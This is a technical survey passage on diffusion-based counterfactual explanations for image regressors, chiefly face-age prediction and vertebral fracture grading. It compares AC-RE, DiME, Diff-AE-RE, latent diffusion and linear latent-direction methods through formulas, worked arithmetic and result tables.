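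### Why AC-RE has no distance penalty

ACE adds a term λ · d(x′, x) to its loss to keep the edit close to the original. The distance d is either ℓ1, which uses absolute differences (λ = 0.001), or ℓ2, which uses squared differences (λ = 0.1). Ha and Bender dropped the term because in their tests it restricted the search too much to change the predicted age.

They present this as an empirical finding, but some arithmetic suggests a reason. Suppose d is the sum of the absolute differences. Once a pixel value differs from the original, the penalty pulls it back with a constant strength of 0.001. The squared error pushes it the other way with a strength of 2 · |ŷ − ỹ| times the slope of the prediction. With the average slope of 0.0008 from the earlier example, the push is 0.00096 at a predicted age of 20, already slightly weaker than the pull. At 70 it is only 0.00016. Since the attack uses only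 the sign of the total, any value with a weaker push than pull moves straight back, and the search can stall well short of 80. (Slopes measured through the filter will differ, so these numbers are only illustrative.)

Only values with steep slopes keep moving, which also explains why ℓ1 gives sparse edits, as Jeanneret and colleagues observed. Their search is less likely to stall because it uses classifiers. It succeeds when two classes are equally likely, and at that point the usual classification loss still has half its maximum slope with respect to the classifier's raw score. For a regressor, a smaller λ or a loss that doesn't flatten near the target might work. Without either, AC-RE relies on the shallow noise, the early stop and the mask to limit its edits.

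### What the edits look like

AC-RE mostly changes texture. For the face with a predicted age of 20, Ha and Bender report that a target of 10 smoothed the skin and a target of 40 darkened it and added texture, with most of the change around the eyes and eyebrows. Targets of 60 and 80 also strengthened the smile lines and darkened the skin further. The cheeks grew redder as the target rose.

Ha and Bender describe the red cheeks as a feature that the ACE paper had also found, but that finding was about smiling. Jeanneret and colleagues noticed high cheekbones and red cheeks in edits towards "smiling", and confirmed that red make-up made the classifier more confident of a smile. Their edits from "young" to "old" often showed a frown instead, and in photographs of one person, adding a frown changed the predicted class. The two observations about cheeks may still have a common source, because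 the regressor reuses the classifier's frozen layers.

This method has much more trouble reshaping a face than deepening a wrinkle, which can darken gradually and look realistic throughout. Widening a jaw requires turning a strip of background into skin, and halfway through, that strip is a faint smear beside the old outline. The denoiser will probably remove the smear because the rest of the noisy image is still consistent with the old jaw, so the gradient does little to move the search toward a wider one. The same problem arises when adding glasses, because the frames are faint at first.

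The absence of glasses from an AC-RE edit is therefore poor evidence that the regressor ignores glasses. Ha and Bender's regressor does respond to them, but the method that frequently added them was their other one, which edits a semantic code. Someone who used only AC-RE could easily have missed the regressor's response to glasses.

ACE had trouble with some large changes too. It succeeded on at least 95% of faces and driving scenes, but when turning zebras into sorrel horses or the reverse, it succeeded on only 47% of images with the ℓ1 penalty (81% with ℓ2). Local colour changes suit the pixel-space approach well. In Ha and Bender's synthetic test, where the regressor predicts the redness of a small square, AC-RE recoloured the square evenly and reproduced the noise in the picture.

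### Guiding the denoising instead

Jeanneret and colleagues had used the diffusion model differently in their 2022 method, DiME. It noises the photograph once and then steers each denoising step with the gradient of the examined model. If z_t is the noisy image at step t, and μ and Σ are the mean and variance of the ordinary denoising step, the guided step is

z_{t−1} = μ(z_t) − Σ(z_t) · g + fresh noise of variance Σ(z_t),

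where g is the gradient of a loss with respect to z_t. The examined model has seen only clean images in training, so its output for z_t would be unreliable. DiME therefore denoises z_t all the way to a clean image x_t, and computes the loss on that:

λ_c · L_class(C(y | x_t)) + λ_p · L_perc(x_t, x).

C(y | x_t) is the probability the classifier gives to the desired class y, and L_class penalises a low one. L_perc measures how much x_t differs from the original in appearance. (A small pixel-distance term also keeps z_t near the original.)

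To explain a regressor, one would replace L_class with the squared error (f(x_t) − ỹ)². The gradient becomes

g = (1/√α_t) · [2λ_c · (f(x_t) − ỹ) · ∇f(x_t) + λ_p · ∇L_perc(x_t, x)].

DiME uses the factor 1/√α_t to convert a gradient on the clean image into one on the noisy image, which avoids backpropagating through the denoising steps. A classification loss typically keeps changing the image after the class has changed, whereas the gradient of the squared error reverses direction if the predicted age overshoots the target. DiME's weights of 8, 10 and 15 for λ_c would need retuning, because a squared error on a scale from 0 to 1 differs in size from a classification loss. One advantage of DiME over AC-RE is that it tests the finished image and tries again with a larger weight if the image fails.

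No one seems to have published a test of this regression version. AC-RE appears to be the only pixel-space diffusion method anyone has tried on an image regressor.

DiME is slow because every guided step includes a complete denoising run. DiME starts at step 60 of a shortened chain of 200, so one attempt runs the network about 59 + 58 + … + 1 = 1,770 times, plus the guided steps themselves. Jeanneret and colleagues found that ACE was 3.6 times faster. DiME also adds more noise than ACE, which lets it change the face more freely, but also the background.

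### Faster and more local edits

Three methods from 2026 address these weaknesses, all tested only on classifiers. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) replaces DiME's inner denoising run with a one-step estimate of the clean image. This change alone reduced the share of successful edits for smiles on CelebA from 97.2% to 55.2%. Strengthening the gradient eightfold raised success to 100% but left visible artefacts. To remove them, the method confines the edit to a mask and restores the noised original everywhere else. It recomputes the mask at every step from the pixels with the steepest classifier gradients (the top 10% for age). The complete method runs more than 30 times faster than DiME and needs about a tenth of ACE's graphics memory.

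*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a single noise level rather than stepping down through many. It updates one noisy image up to 15 times, using a separate generator that predicts the clean image in one step, and stops once the classifier gives the desired class a probability of 0.85. It produced 1,000 counterfactuals in 6.37 minutes, about three times faster than MaskDiME. That time excludes training the generator, which took 20.4 hours for CelebA on four graphics cards, whereas MaskDiME reuses an existing diffusion model.

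Zeng and colleagues compare the methods by using each to change the predicted age class of CelebA faces. FID measures how much the overall statistics of the edited images differ from those of real images, so lower is better.

| Method | FID | Attributes changed | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 4.15 | 3.13 | 99.0% |
| ACE (ℓ1) | 1.45 | 3.20 | 96.2% |
| MaskDiME | 0.77 | 2.22 | 100% |
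| FiRe | 0.73 | 1.81 | 100% |

The FID column favors methods that use masks, because pixels copied from the original are already realistic. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this bias. The success rates of older methods also call for some caution, because both 2026 comparisons give ACE with the ℓ2 penalty a rate of 77.5%, while the ACE paper reports 99.35% for what looks like the same configuration.

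FiRe's experiments also show how the amount of noise affects the edits. The success rate for smile edits rose from 87.3% with a noise weight of 0.2 and an image weight of 0.8 to 99.9% with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. Adding more noise did not raise it further and made the images less realistic. The best setting has a noise-to-image ratio of 0.67, close to the 0.72 estimated above for ACE and AC-RE.

Masks like MaskDiME's would behave differently with a regressor. The gradient of the squared error is the gradient of the prediction times the scalar 2(ŷ − ỹ), so the ranking of the pixels doesn't depend on the target, and edits towards ages 10 and 80 would start with the same mask. A tenth of the pixels may be too few for a change of 60 years, although the mask can move during the search. FiRe's early stop would carry over easily, with the tolerance replacing the probability threshold.

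*CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) uses flow matching instead of diffusion. A network learns a velocity for every pixel, and following these velocities gradually turns an image of one class into an image of another. The classifier helps to train the network, but producing a counterfactual requires no search and no classifier gradients. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, every edit reached the desired class. Only 16% did with FastDiME, an earlier method that speeds up DiME, and it used about 900 times as much computation per image.

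Sevellec and colleagues did not measure how local the edits are. They observed that the predicted class usually changes early on the path, and that the rest of the path makes the image a more convincing member of the new class. Much of the final edit is therefore not needed to change the prediction, which is a drawback in an explanation. With a regressor, one could condition the network on a target age and stop along the path once the prediction is within the tolerance, but that would require training on pairs of faces with different predicted ages rather than on pairs of classes.

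## Editing the latent code of a diffusion autoencoder

AC-RE can deepen a wrinkle but has difficulty widening a jaw, because a half-widened jaw looks wrong and the denoiser removes it. Ha and Bender's other method, Diffusion Autoencoder Regression Explanations (Diff-AE-RE), encodes the face as a short vector and edits that vector instead of the pixels. A diffusion model then redraws the whole face from the edited vector.

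### Two codes for one photograph

Diff-AE-RE generates images with the diffusion autoencoder (Diff-AE), which Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Diffusion Autoencoders* to fix a weakness of DDIM, a deterministic sampler. DDIM can encode a photograph as a noise map and decode it again, but the noise map mostly reflects the photograph's pixel values. When the researchers blended the noise maps of two faces, the decoded pictures kept the composition and background colours but resembled neither person.

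A Diff-AE encodes an image as two codes, a semantic code z and a stochastic code x_T. The semantic encoder, a convolutional network, maps the clean image x_0 to z, a vector of 512 numbers. The stochastic code x_T is a noise map with as many numbers as the image. The decoder is a DDIM whose network takes z, the noisy image x_t and the step number t as inputs.

Training works as for an ordinary diffusion model, except that the denoising network also receives z and the semantic encoder is trained along with it. Training requires no labels. The encoder learns to put into z whatever helps most with denoising, which at high noise levels is the general appearance of the face. Fine detail mostly doesn't fit, because a 256 × 256 photograph has 196,608 numbers and z has 512.

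Training does not use the stochastic code, x_T. One computes it for a photograph by running the trained DDIM backwards, from the clean image to pure noise. This is the deterministic inversion from the first section, except that the noise estimate also depends on z. The stochastic code contains whatever information about the image z leaves out.

To check what each code stores, Preechakul and colleagues kept z fixed and drew x_T at random. Small details of the hair, skin, eyes and mouth varied, but the overall appearance stayed the same. Changing z produced completely different people. They also measured reconstruction error on 128 × 128 versions of CelebA-HQ faces, which the model had not seen in training. The mean squared error was 0.00006 with both codes, 0.007 with z and a random x_T, and 0.002 for a DDIM without a semantic code. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these correspond to typical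 errors of about 2, 21 and 11 brightness levels out of 255.

The way z enters the decoder affects what kind of edits are possible. Inside the network, a layer's output consists of many channels, each a map of where some feature occurs. If h is such an output, the decoder replaces it with

z_s · (t_s · GroupNorm(h) + t_b),

where GroupNorm standardises the values, t_s and t_b depend on the step number, and z_s contains one multiplier per channel, computed from z. Each multiplier applies to every location in the picture. A channel that responds only to mouths still allows a local edit, and Preechakul and colleagues could change a smile while leaving the rest of the face mostly alone. But z has no coordinates with which to single out one spot. They acknowledge that tasks requiring precise local information may need a code laid out as a two-dimensional map. A hairline fracture in an X-ray might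 be such a case.

A Diff-AE is not a latent diffusion model, although people loosely call both of them latent methods. A latent diffusion model adds and removes noise in a compressed version of the image. In a Diff-AE, the noise goes into the pixels, and the semantic code only steers the denoising. (Preechakul and colleagues did train a second diffusion model on the semantic codes, but only to invent codes for new faces. Diff-AE-RE doesn't use it.)

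### The search

Let G(z, x_T) be the image that the decoder produces from the two codes, f the regressor and ỹ the target value. For the photograph of the 20-year-old and a target of 80, Diff-AE-RE works as follows:

1. Encode the photograph to get z and x_T, and make a copy of z, called z′.
2. Decode z′ and x_T into an image, starting from x_T and removing noise in 10 steps.
3. Run the regressor on this image. If the prediction is within 0.05 of the target, stop.
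4. Send the gradient of the loss back through the regressor and the denoising steps to z′.
5. Update z′ with the optimiser Adam, at a learning rate of 0.002, and return to step 2.

The stochastic code stays fixed, so the search can change only 512 numbers, compared with 196,608 in AC-RE. Meaningless pixel patterns are much harder to produce this way because the decoder generates every image the regressor receives.

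The decoder also starts from complete noise, whereas AC-RE's filter starts from a lightly noised photograph that retains the outline of the original face. This probably explains why Diff-AE-RE can reshape a face, for example by changing the jaw. The changed code influences every denoising step, including the earliest ones, which determine the face's broad outline.

Ha and Bender used the pretrained model of Preechakul and colleagues, which was trained on FFHQ, another collection of face photographs. FFHQ and CelebA-HQ have similarly cropped faces, so the model needed no further training. A different kind of image would require training a new Diff-AE, and good reconstructions alone would not show that it suits the task. Preechakul and colleagues warn that a Diff-AE can reconstruct images unlike its training data quite well, because the large stochastic code carries the detail, even though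 the semantic code becomes unusable for interpretation or blending. A better check is to change the semantic code slightly and see how the image changes.

Diff-AE-RE has no refinement stage. In the test where AC-RE altered a face that already had the target age of 20, Diff-AE-RE stopped immediately, and its counterfactual was identical to the reconstruction.

### The distance penalty and the optimiser

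Unlike AC-RE, Diff-AE-RE has a penalty for the size of the edit, which it measures in the semantic code. The search minimises

(f(G(z′, x_T)) − ỹ)² + λ · Σ_i |z′_i − z_i|,

with λ = 10⁻⁵. The sum is the ℓ1 distance between the two codes.

If the 512 numbers change by 0.5 on average, the distance is 256 and the penalty is 0.00256. The 0.5 is only an illustration, since the real amount depends on the scale of the code. The squared error starts at 0.36 for a face predicted to be 20 and falls to 0.0025 at the edge of the tolerance. So the penalty is negligible for most of the search and about as large as the squared error at the end.

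This comparison somewhat exaggerates the penalty's influence, because the search responds to the slopes of the two terms rather than their sizes. Raising the prediction from 0.20 to 0.75 by moving the code a total distance of 256 requires the prediction to have an average slope of about 0.0021. For a number in the code with that slope, the squared error at the edge of the tolerance has a gradient of 2 · 0.05 · 0.0021, or 0.00021, about twenty times the penalty's opposing gradient of 0.00001. The penalty outweighs the error only for numbers whose slope is below 0.0001, which have hardly any influence on the predicted age. At the start of the search, this threshold is 0.000008.

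Adam divides each number's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so a number with a tiny but steady gradient moves by about 0.002 per iteration, as fast as the most influential number in the code. Without a penalty to hold them back, many uninfluential numbers could drift far and change the hair or the background while barely affecting the predicted age.

Ha and Bender's ablation study fits this account. They tried ℓ1 and ℓ2 distances, in the code and in the pixels, with λ between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻². Without a penalty, the edits were aggressive and included some meaningless changes. An ℓ2 penalty on the code helped somewhat, and an ℓ1 penalty gave the most meaningful edits and the best image quality. If their ℓ2 penalty uses squared differences, as ACE's does, its pull on each number in the code weakens as that number nears its original value. At a distance of 0.01, it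 is a fiftieth of the ℓ1 pull, so it does little to stop small drifts.

A penalty on the pixels left both the image and the predicted age almost unchanged. A likely reason is that a photograph has 384 times as many numbers as the code. If the distance is a sum over all pixel values, an average change of 0.05 gives a penalty of about 0.1 at λ = 10⁻⁵, roughly 40 times the squared error at the edge of the tolerance. A smaller λ might help, but a pixel penalty also wrongly discourages edits such as widening a jaw, which changes many pixels even though a viewer sees it as a single change.

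Ha and Bender found that plain gradient descent, with or without momentum, needed impractically low learning rates. Plain descent takes steps proportional to the gradient, so a rate that is safe for the most sensitive numbers in the latent code may barely change the others. With Adam, lower learning rates gave smoother and more realistic edits, while higher ones risked leaving the data manifold. At the safe rate, changing a number by 0.5 takes about 250 iterations, each of which runs the decoder's network 10 times and then backpropagates through all 10 runs.

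Ha and Bender made all these comparisons by eye, and they give example images but no scores. The comparisons are good enough for choosing settings on CelebA-HQ, but anyone using another dataset should repeat them.

### Reshaped faces and lost grain

For the face predicted to be 20, a target age of 10 gave darker, rounder eyes, darker hair and skin, and a slimmer neck, but it also darkened the whole picture. Ha and Bender treat this as a failure of sparsity. One would expect this kind of side effect from a code whose multipliers apply to the whole image at once.

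With a target of 40, the edit added an earring but otherwise mostly changed the shape of the smile and nose, with slight changes to the lips and neck. At 60, the jaw and neck had changed shape, the hair was thinner and there were more wrinkles. At 80, the lips and eyebrows were thinner, the chin was rounder, the neck was wider still and a second row of teeth had disappeared. AC-RE mostly changed the skin texture of the same face. In other faces, Diff-AE-RE also changed the colour of the teeth and frequently added glasses.

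Diff-AE-RE preserves fine detail less exactly than AC-RE. In the synthetic test with the red square, it recoloured the square well but lost the faint random noise in the picture, which AC-RE kept. In one image it also shifted the square slightly, so the square's border no longer lined up with the edge of the image.

Ha and Bender attribute the lost noise to the fact that Diff-AE-RE rebuilds the picture from complete noise using only the two codes. This can't be the whole explanation, because the stochastic code exists to preserve such detail. The small number of decoding steps probably matters too. Preechakul and colleagues measured reconstructions with LPIPS, a score for how different two images look, where lower is better. With 100 steps, the correct stochastic code scored 0.011 and a random one 0.073. With 10 steps, the scores were 0.078 and 0.085, so most of the benefit of the correct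 code had disappeared. (Ha and Bender encode with 250 steps and decode with 10, so their figures may differ.)

Decoding z′ with the original noise map x_T also changes fine detail, because the inversion computed x_T for z. This is harmless if the detail is a strand of hair, but if a regressor relies on fine texture, such as the grain of bone in an X-ray, Diff-AE-RE may alter that texture as a side effect or fail to show its importance.

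### Why latent steps stay near realistic images

Ha and Bender say their method is heavily inspired by *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2024), which gives a mathematical argument for editing latent codes. A diffeomorphism is a smooth, reversible change of coordinates. Dombrowski and colleagues regard pixels as a poor choice of coordinates for images because most directions in pixel space lead away from realistic pictures. A generator G that turns a latent code z into an image x = G(z) provides better coordinates.

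Let J be the matrix of slopes of G, with one entry for every pair of a pixel value and a latent number. By the chain rule, the gradient of the prediction with respect to the code is Jᵀ∇f, where ∇f is the gradient with respect to the pixels. A gradient step of size η changes the code by η · Jᵀ∇f, and this changes the image by approximately

Δx = η · J Jᵀ ∇f.

A step in pixel space would change the image by η · ∇f. A step in latent space multiplies this change by J Jᵀ, which strengthens the directions in which the generator readily changes the image and weakens the others.

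In a simple example, the image space has two directions, one along the data manifold and one off it. A small change in the first latent number moves the image along the manifold by ten times that change, and a small change in the second moves it off the manifold by a tenth of that change. J Jᵀ then multiplies the first part of the gradient by 100 and the second by 0.01. If the regressor's slope is ten times steeper off the manifold, as it may well be for adversarial patterns, a pixel step moves the image ten times as far off the manifold as along it, while a latent step moves it 1,000 times as far along the manifold as off it.

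Dombrowski and colleagues prove that a well-trained generator has this property when the data lies in a thin layer around the manifold. Their first theorem covers normalizing flows, which are exactly invertible networks whose latent code has as many numbers as the image. A flow learns to turn random codes from a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, into the distribution of real images. If it has learned this well, it maps almost all of the codes into the thin layer. To do this, it must compress their distribution strongly in the directions that lead off the manifold, so changing the code hardly moves the image in those directions. As the layer's thickness goes to zero, so does the off-manifold part of J Jᵀ.

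One example used data on a helix in three-dimensional space. Over 1,000 successful searches, the median distance from the helix was 2.34 after gradient steps in the original coordinates and 0.01 after steps in the flow's coordinates.

Ha and Bender also tested a regressor that predicts the number of pedestrians in video frames from a shopping mall. For frames with few people, the search raised the predicted count until it reached 10, and for crowded frames it lowered the count to 0.01. Ha and Bender describe the search as only maximising or minimising the count, but it did have these stopping values. It did not allow a free choice of target between them. Edits that raised the count added people at the edge of the picture or around areas that were already dark. Edits that lowered it replaced people with floor, including the lines between the tiles. Direct gradient steps on the pixels also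 changed the predicted count, but without visibly adding or removing anyone. A second counting network, trained separately, gave predictions much closer to the targets for the latent edits than for the pixel edits.

The preference for dark areas is hard to interpret. The regressor may treat dark patches as partial evidence of a person, or a person may be easier for the flow to draw where the picture is already dark.

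Dombrowski and colleagues used no distance penalty. They compared their method with an earlier one that does the same search but penalises the difference between the edited and original images. A heavier penalty kept the image closer to the original, but the search took longer and the edits were less effective on a separately trained classifier. This agrees with Ha and Bender's poor results with a pixel penalty.

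### What remains unproved for diffusion autoencoders

Flows need a lot of memory for large images, so Dombrowski and colleagues also consider ordinary autoencoders and generative adversarial networks, whose codes are smaller. Their second theorem gives a similar guarantee for these under stronger assumptions, including that the generator can produce every image on the data manifold. Ha and Bender leave the analysis of diffusion autoencoders to future work, and several obstacles prevent applying the theorem directly to these models.

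With the stochastic code x_T fixed, the Diff-AE's decoder can't produce every realistic face, because many faces need a different x_T. One could count x_T as part of the latent code, but the code would then have 197,120 numbers, breaking the theory's assumption that it has no more numbers than the image. The search would also use only a small part of that code.

The intuition behind the proofs relies on codes following a known distribution, such as a Gaussian, so that a short step from a typical code leads to another typical code. Preechakul and colleagues imposed no distribution on the semantic codes, to keep them as expressive as possible. A search could therefore reach a z′ that no real face would produce, and the decoder's output for such a code is unpredictable. Their second diffusion model, which generates new codes, has learned which codes are typical. Using it to keep the search near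 typical codes seems worth trying.

Adam complicates the argument too. The formula for Δx assumes plain gradient steps, but Adam rescales every latent number separately. In the example with two directions, Adam would move both latent numbers by about the same amount, and the image would move along the manifold by 100 to 1 instead of 1,000 to 1. That is still a strong preference, but weaker than the formula promises. (Dombrowski and colleagues used Adam in their image experiments as well, so this gap between theory and practice isn't peculiar to diffusion autoencoders.)

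*Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) examines searches in the latent space of a variational autoencoder, using toy and tabular data. Ordinary gradient steps there can pass through regions with little data and end at counterfactuals that stray from the data distribution. The paper proposes measuring latent distance so that a path through such regions counts as very long. It also criticises flows for representing holes in the data poorly, since a flow stretches one continuous cloud of codes over the data and tends to cover the gaps.

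For the age regressor, such a gap might lie between faces with and without glasses, and a search that stops inside it could produce half-formed frames. Ha and Bender's pictures suggest that this is uncommon at their learning rate, but the pictures come from one dataset and one generator.

### Latent diffusion and its veto

A latent diffusion model would remove the need to train a generator for every new kind of image, because large ones such as Stable Diffusion can already generate images of a wide range of subjects from a text prompt. In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Schrodi, Farid and colleagues use these models in their method, LDCE, to explain image classifiers.

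LDCE compresses the original photograph with an autoencoder, adds noise, and then steers the denoising. At each step it estimates the clean image, decodes it, runs the classifier on it and computes a gradient with respect to the noisy compressed image u_t. For a regressor, one would replace the classification loss with the squared error, so the steered noise estimate becomes

ε̂ + s · √(1 − α_t) · ∇(f(x̂_0) − ỹ)²,

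where x̂_0 is now the decoded estimate of the clean image, the gradient is with respect to u_t, and s sets the strength.

On its own, this steering made blurry and unrealistic images, so Schrodi and colleagues added a filter called consensus guidance. The diffusion model can estimate the noise with or without a prompt, such as the name of the desired class. The difference between the two estimates points towards images that fit the prompt better, so the diffusion model also acts as a kind of classifier. LDCE uses this difference only to filter the gradient of the classifier being examined. At each location in the compressed image, it measures the angle between the two directions and sets the gradient to zero if the angle exceeds a threshold.

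The filter made the edits more realistic, but fewer of them succeeded. For a classifier of everyday objects and animals, the text-prompted version's FID fell from 38.0 to 21.0, and the share of its edits that changed the predicted class fell from 98.5% to 84.4%.

With a regressor, the filter would cause two further difficulties. First, the prompt has to express the target value. "A photograph of an 80-year-old" may work, but a general-purpose model probably has no useful representation of "a fracture of severity 2.4". Schrodi and colleagues caution that such models may perform poorly in specialised areas such as biomedical images. Second, the direction of the prompt would have to change during the search. If the predicted age overshoots 80 and reaches 90, the gradient of the squared error reverses and points towards younger faces, while the prompt still points towards older ones. The filter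 would then block most of the correction.

A more basic problem is that the filter can hide shortcuts, because it removes changes that the diffusion model doesn't associate with the prompt. If a regressor had learned to predict a lower age when there is a red carpet in the background, the gradient would push the edit towards a red carpet, but a prompt for a young person probably would not, so the filter could remove the evidence. Schrodi and colleagues acknowledge that consensus guidance can suppress the examined model's signal. They suggest generating several counterfactuals from different noise, since a feature missing from one may appear in another. For a regressor, it would also make sense to compare edits made with and without the filter, accepting some blur to see what the filter removed.

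Schrodi and colleagues tested LDCE on four classifiers, for everyday objects, faces, flowers and pets. Ha and Bender suggest applying their own regression methods to newer diffusion models but did not try it.

### Pairing images in a latent space

Flow matching can avoid the search. *LeapFactual* (2025) uses conditional flow matching to make visual counterfactuals, as does CounterFlow, the method by Sevellec and colleagues from the previous section. CounterFlow's flow operates on pixels, but its training uses a latent space. The network learns to turn one class into another from pairs of images, one from each class. Sevellec and colleagues pair images that are close in the latent space of a pretrained variational autoencoder, so that they are similar in content and not just in pixel values.

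For an age regressor, the equivalent would be to match each face with a predicted age of 20 to a similar face with a predicted age of 80. A network trained on these pairs could then age a new face in one pass, without the hundreds of decoding runs that Diff-AE-RE may need. But if older-looking people in the training images wear glasses more often, many of the matched older faces will have glasses, and the network will learn to add them even if they don't affect the regressor's prediction. In Diff-AE-RE, the regressor's gradient drives every update of the code, so added glasses are better evidence that the regressor responds to them. The decoder may still draw glasses, though, because they tend to accompany other signs of age in its training data.

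## Moving along a learned direction instead of searching

Diff-AE-RE has to search because its regressor is a deep network that takes pixels as input. The slope of the prediction with respect to each number in the semantic code differs between faces and changes during the edit, so the search must recompute it at every step. If the regressor were a linear function of the semantic code, the slopes would be constant, and a formula could replace the search.

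Atad, Schinz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Medical Image Classification and Regression using Diffusion Autoencoder*, built models of this kind for medical images. Their main example is grading how badly a vertebra has collapsed.

### From a decision plane to a severity grade

The method has four steps:

1. Train a diffusion autoencoder on images without labels.
2. Encode the labelled images and fit a linear classifier that separates healthy from diseased ones by their semantic codes.
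3. Measure how far each code lies from the classifier's decision plane, and fit a straight line that converts this distance to a severity grade.
4. To edit an image, run the conversion backwards to find the distance for the desired grade, move the code to that distance, and decode it together with the original stochastic code.

Let w be the semantic code (z in the previous section), n the classifier's 512 weights and b its constant term. The decision plane consists of the codes for which n·w + b = 0. The signed distance of a code from the plane is

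dist(w) = (n·w + b) / ‖n‖,

where ‖n‖ is the length of n. It is positive on the diseased side and negative on the healthy side. The calibration is a straight line, grade = a · dist(w) + c, and the model rounds the result to the nearest whole grade. To reach a target grade ỹ, the code must lie at distance (ỹ − c)/a, so the edit is

w′ = w + ((ỹ − c)/a − dist(w)) · n/‖n‖.

Because the unit vector n/‖n‖ is perpendicular to the plane, moving along it is the shortest way to reach the target grade. This exactly solves the original counterfactual problem of finding the smallest change that gives the desired output, as long as the change is measured in the semantic code.

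In an invented example, the code has only two numbers. Let n = (3, 4), so ‖n‖ = 5, and let b = −5. Suppose healthy vertebrae lie at an average distance of −1.5 and severe fractures, grade 3, at 4.5. The line through these two points has a = 0.5 and c = 0.75, so one grade corresponds to two units of distance. A vertebra with the code w = (−0.5, −0.25) has n·w + b = −7.5, which gives a distance of −1.5 and a grade of 0. Grade 2 requires a distance of (2 − 0.75)/0.5 = 2.5, which is 4 units further along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The new code is w′ = (1.9, 2.95). It has n·w′ + b = 12.5, which gives a distance of 2.5 and a grade of 2.

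For yes-or-no diagnoses, Atad and colleagues reflect the code to the mirror position on the other side of the plane:

w_ce = w − 2 · dist(w) · n/‖n‖.

The vertebra above would land at (1.3, 2.15), a distance of +1.5. The formula printed in their paper omits n/‖n‖, so it subtracts a single number from a vector. Most software would subtract that number from every entry of the code, giving (2.5, 2.75) and a distance of 2.7. With 512 weights of mixed signs, the result might not cross the plane.

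Encoding an image took 250 runs of the diffusion network and decoding an edited one took 100, with no backpropagation. This is probably much less computation than a Diff-AE-RE search.

The idea of using distance as a measurement comes from *LARGE* (Nitzan, Gal and colleagues, 2021), which used a generative adversarial network. Moving the network's latent code a fixed distance in a suitable direction changed an attribute by a roughly fixed amount. For head angle, a straight line accounted for 92% of the variation. To estimate age, Nitzan and colleagues derived the direction from the phrases "young face" and "old face" and calibrated the distance on 20 labelled photographs. The estimates were off by 7.46 years on average, about the same as the 7.59 years for a purpose-built method trained on 20,000 photographs. They found a roughly linear relationship for every attribute they tested, but doubt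 it holds universally.

### How well the distance predicts the grade

The fracture data consisted of 12,019 CT slices, each 96 × 96 pixels and centred on one vertebra. Of these, 1,248 showed a fracture, but only 220 of the fractures had a grade on the Genant scale, which radiologists use to record how much height a vertebra has lost. An earlier version of the same work, *Semantic Latent Space Regression of Diffusion Autoencoders for Vertebral Fracture Grading* (Keicher, Atad and colleagues, 2023), gives the height loss as up to 25% for grade 1, 25–40% for grade 2 and more than 40% for grade 3. There were 74 examples of grade 1, 102 of grade 2 and 44 of grade 3.

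Because the grades were noisy, the researchers left out grade 1 and trained the classifier to separate healthy vertebrae from grades 2 and 3. The classifier's training objective needs only yes-or-no labels, which the researchers say is all the method requires, but the calibration also needs some vertebrae that a radiologist has graded as severe.

The table shows their results for detecting and grading fractures. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fractured vertebra gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score, where 1 is perfect. Here it is averaged over grades 0, 2 and 3. A support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier that places its plane to leave a wide margin between the two groups.

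| Model | Detection (AUC) | Grading (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer, straight line through grades 0 and 3 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| SVM, straight line through grades 0 and 3 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| SVM, straight line fitted to grades 0, 2 and 3 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| SVM, cubic curve fitted to grades 0, 2 and 3 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| SVM trained on the grades themselves | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| DenseNet trained on the images and grades | 0.98 | 0.65 |

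The linear layer detects fractures better than the SVM but grades them worse. This isn't surprising, because the classifier's training only rewards putting a vertebra on the correct side of the plane, not placing severe fractures further out than moderate ones. The SVM trained on the grades did better with the same codes, so the codes seem to contain more information about severity than the distance from a single plane captures. With so few graded fractures, though, small differences between the rows may be due to chance.

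Grading was weaker on other images. For spinal disc degeneration, which has five grades, F1 was 0.25 with an SVM and 0.33 with the other linear classifier. For diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that also has five grades, the scores were 0.31 and 0.25. The average error was 0.7 to 0.9 of a grade in both tasks. A DenseNet scored only 0.30 and 0.32, so the linear design isn't the main problem. The images were small (64 × 64 and 128 × 128 pixels), and each task had fewer than 1,500 labelled examples.

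A clinician who looked at some of the edits raised several objections. A disc edited to the worst grade, V, showed only a slight loss of signal and hardly any loss of height, and the clinician would have graded it II. Edits from diseased to healthy retinas added blur. In one brain scan, an edit meant to remove the swelling around a tumour removed only part of it.

A decoded picture that doesn't look like a convincing grade V may accurately reflect a flaw in the model. But the model gave that grade to the edited code, and it might grade the decoded picture differently. Encoding the picture again and grading the new code would test this. If the result is still V, the model assigns the worst grade to a disc that a clinician considers nearly healthy.

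### Equal steps in the code and unequal steps in severity

Predicting a grade is ordinal regression, in which the output is a category from an ordered list, such as none, mild, moderate and severe. Ordinary classification ignores the order, so mistaking "none" for "severe" counts as no worse than mistaking it for "mild". Ordinary regression treats the grades as evenly spaced numbers, so the step from "none" to "mild" counts the same as the step from "moderate" to "severe", even though an ordinal scale doesn't define the size of its steps.

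The straight-line calibration assigns the same latent distance to every grade, although the grades cover unequal ranges of height loss. On the Genant scale, grade 1 spans 25 percentage points, grade 2 spans 15, and grade 3 covers everything above 40%. The latent distance may not be proportional to height loss either. When Atad and colleagues replaced the straight line with a cubic curve, the result improved from 0.42 to 0.56, which suggests a non-linear relationship, as they acknowledge. However, a cubic curve is harder to invert. If it rises, falls and rises again, several distances can correspond to the same grade, and someone must choose between them.

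A generator of retina images provides some independent evidence about spacing. In *Ordinal Diffusion Models for Color Fundus Images*, Schmidt, Berens and Müller (2026) trained a latent diffusion model that takes the severity of diabetic retinopathy as a single number. One version spaced the five stages evenly. Another learned the spacing from 127,144 images while keeping the stages in order. The learned gaps were small from "no disease" to "moderate" and large from "severe" to "proliferative", the last stage, in which new blood vessels grow.

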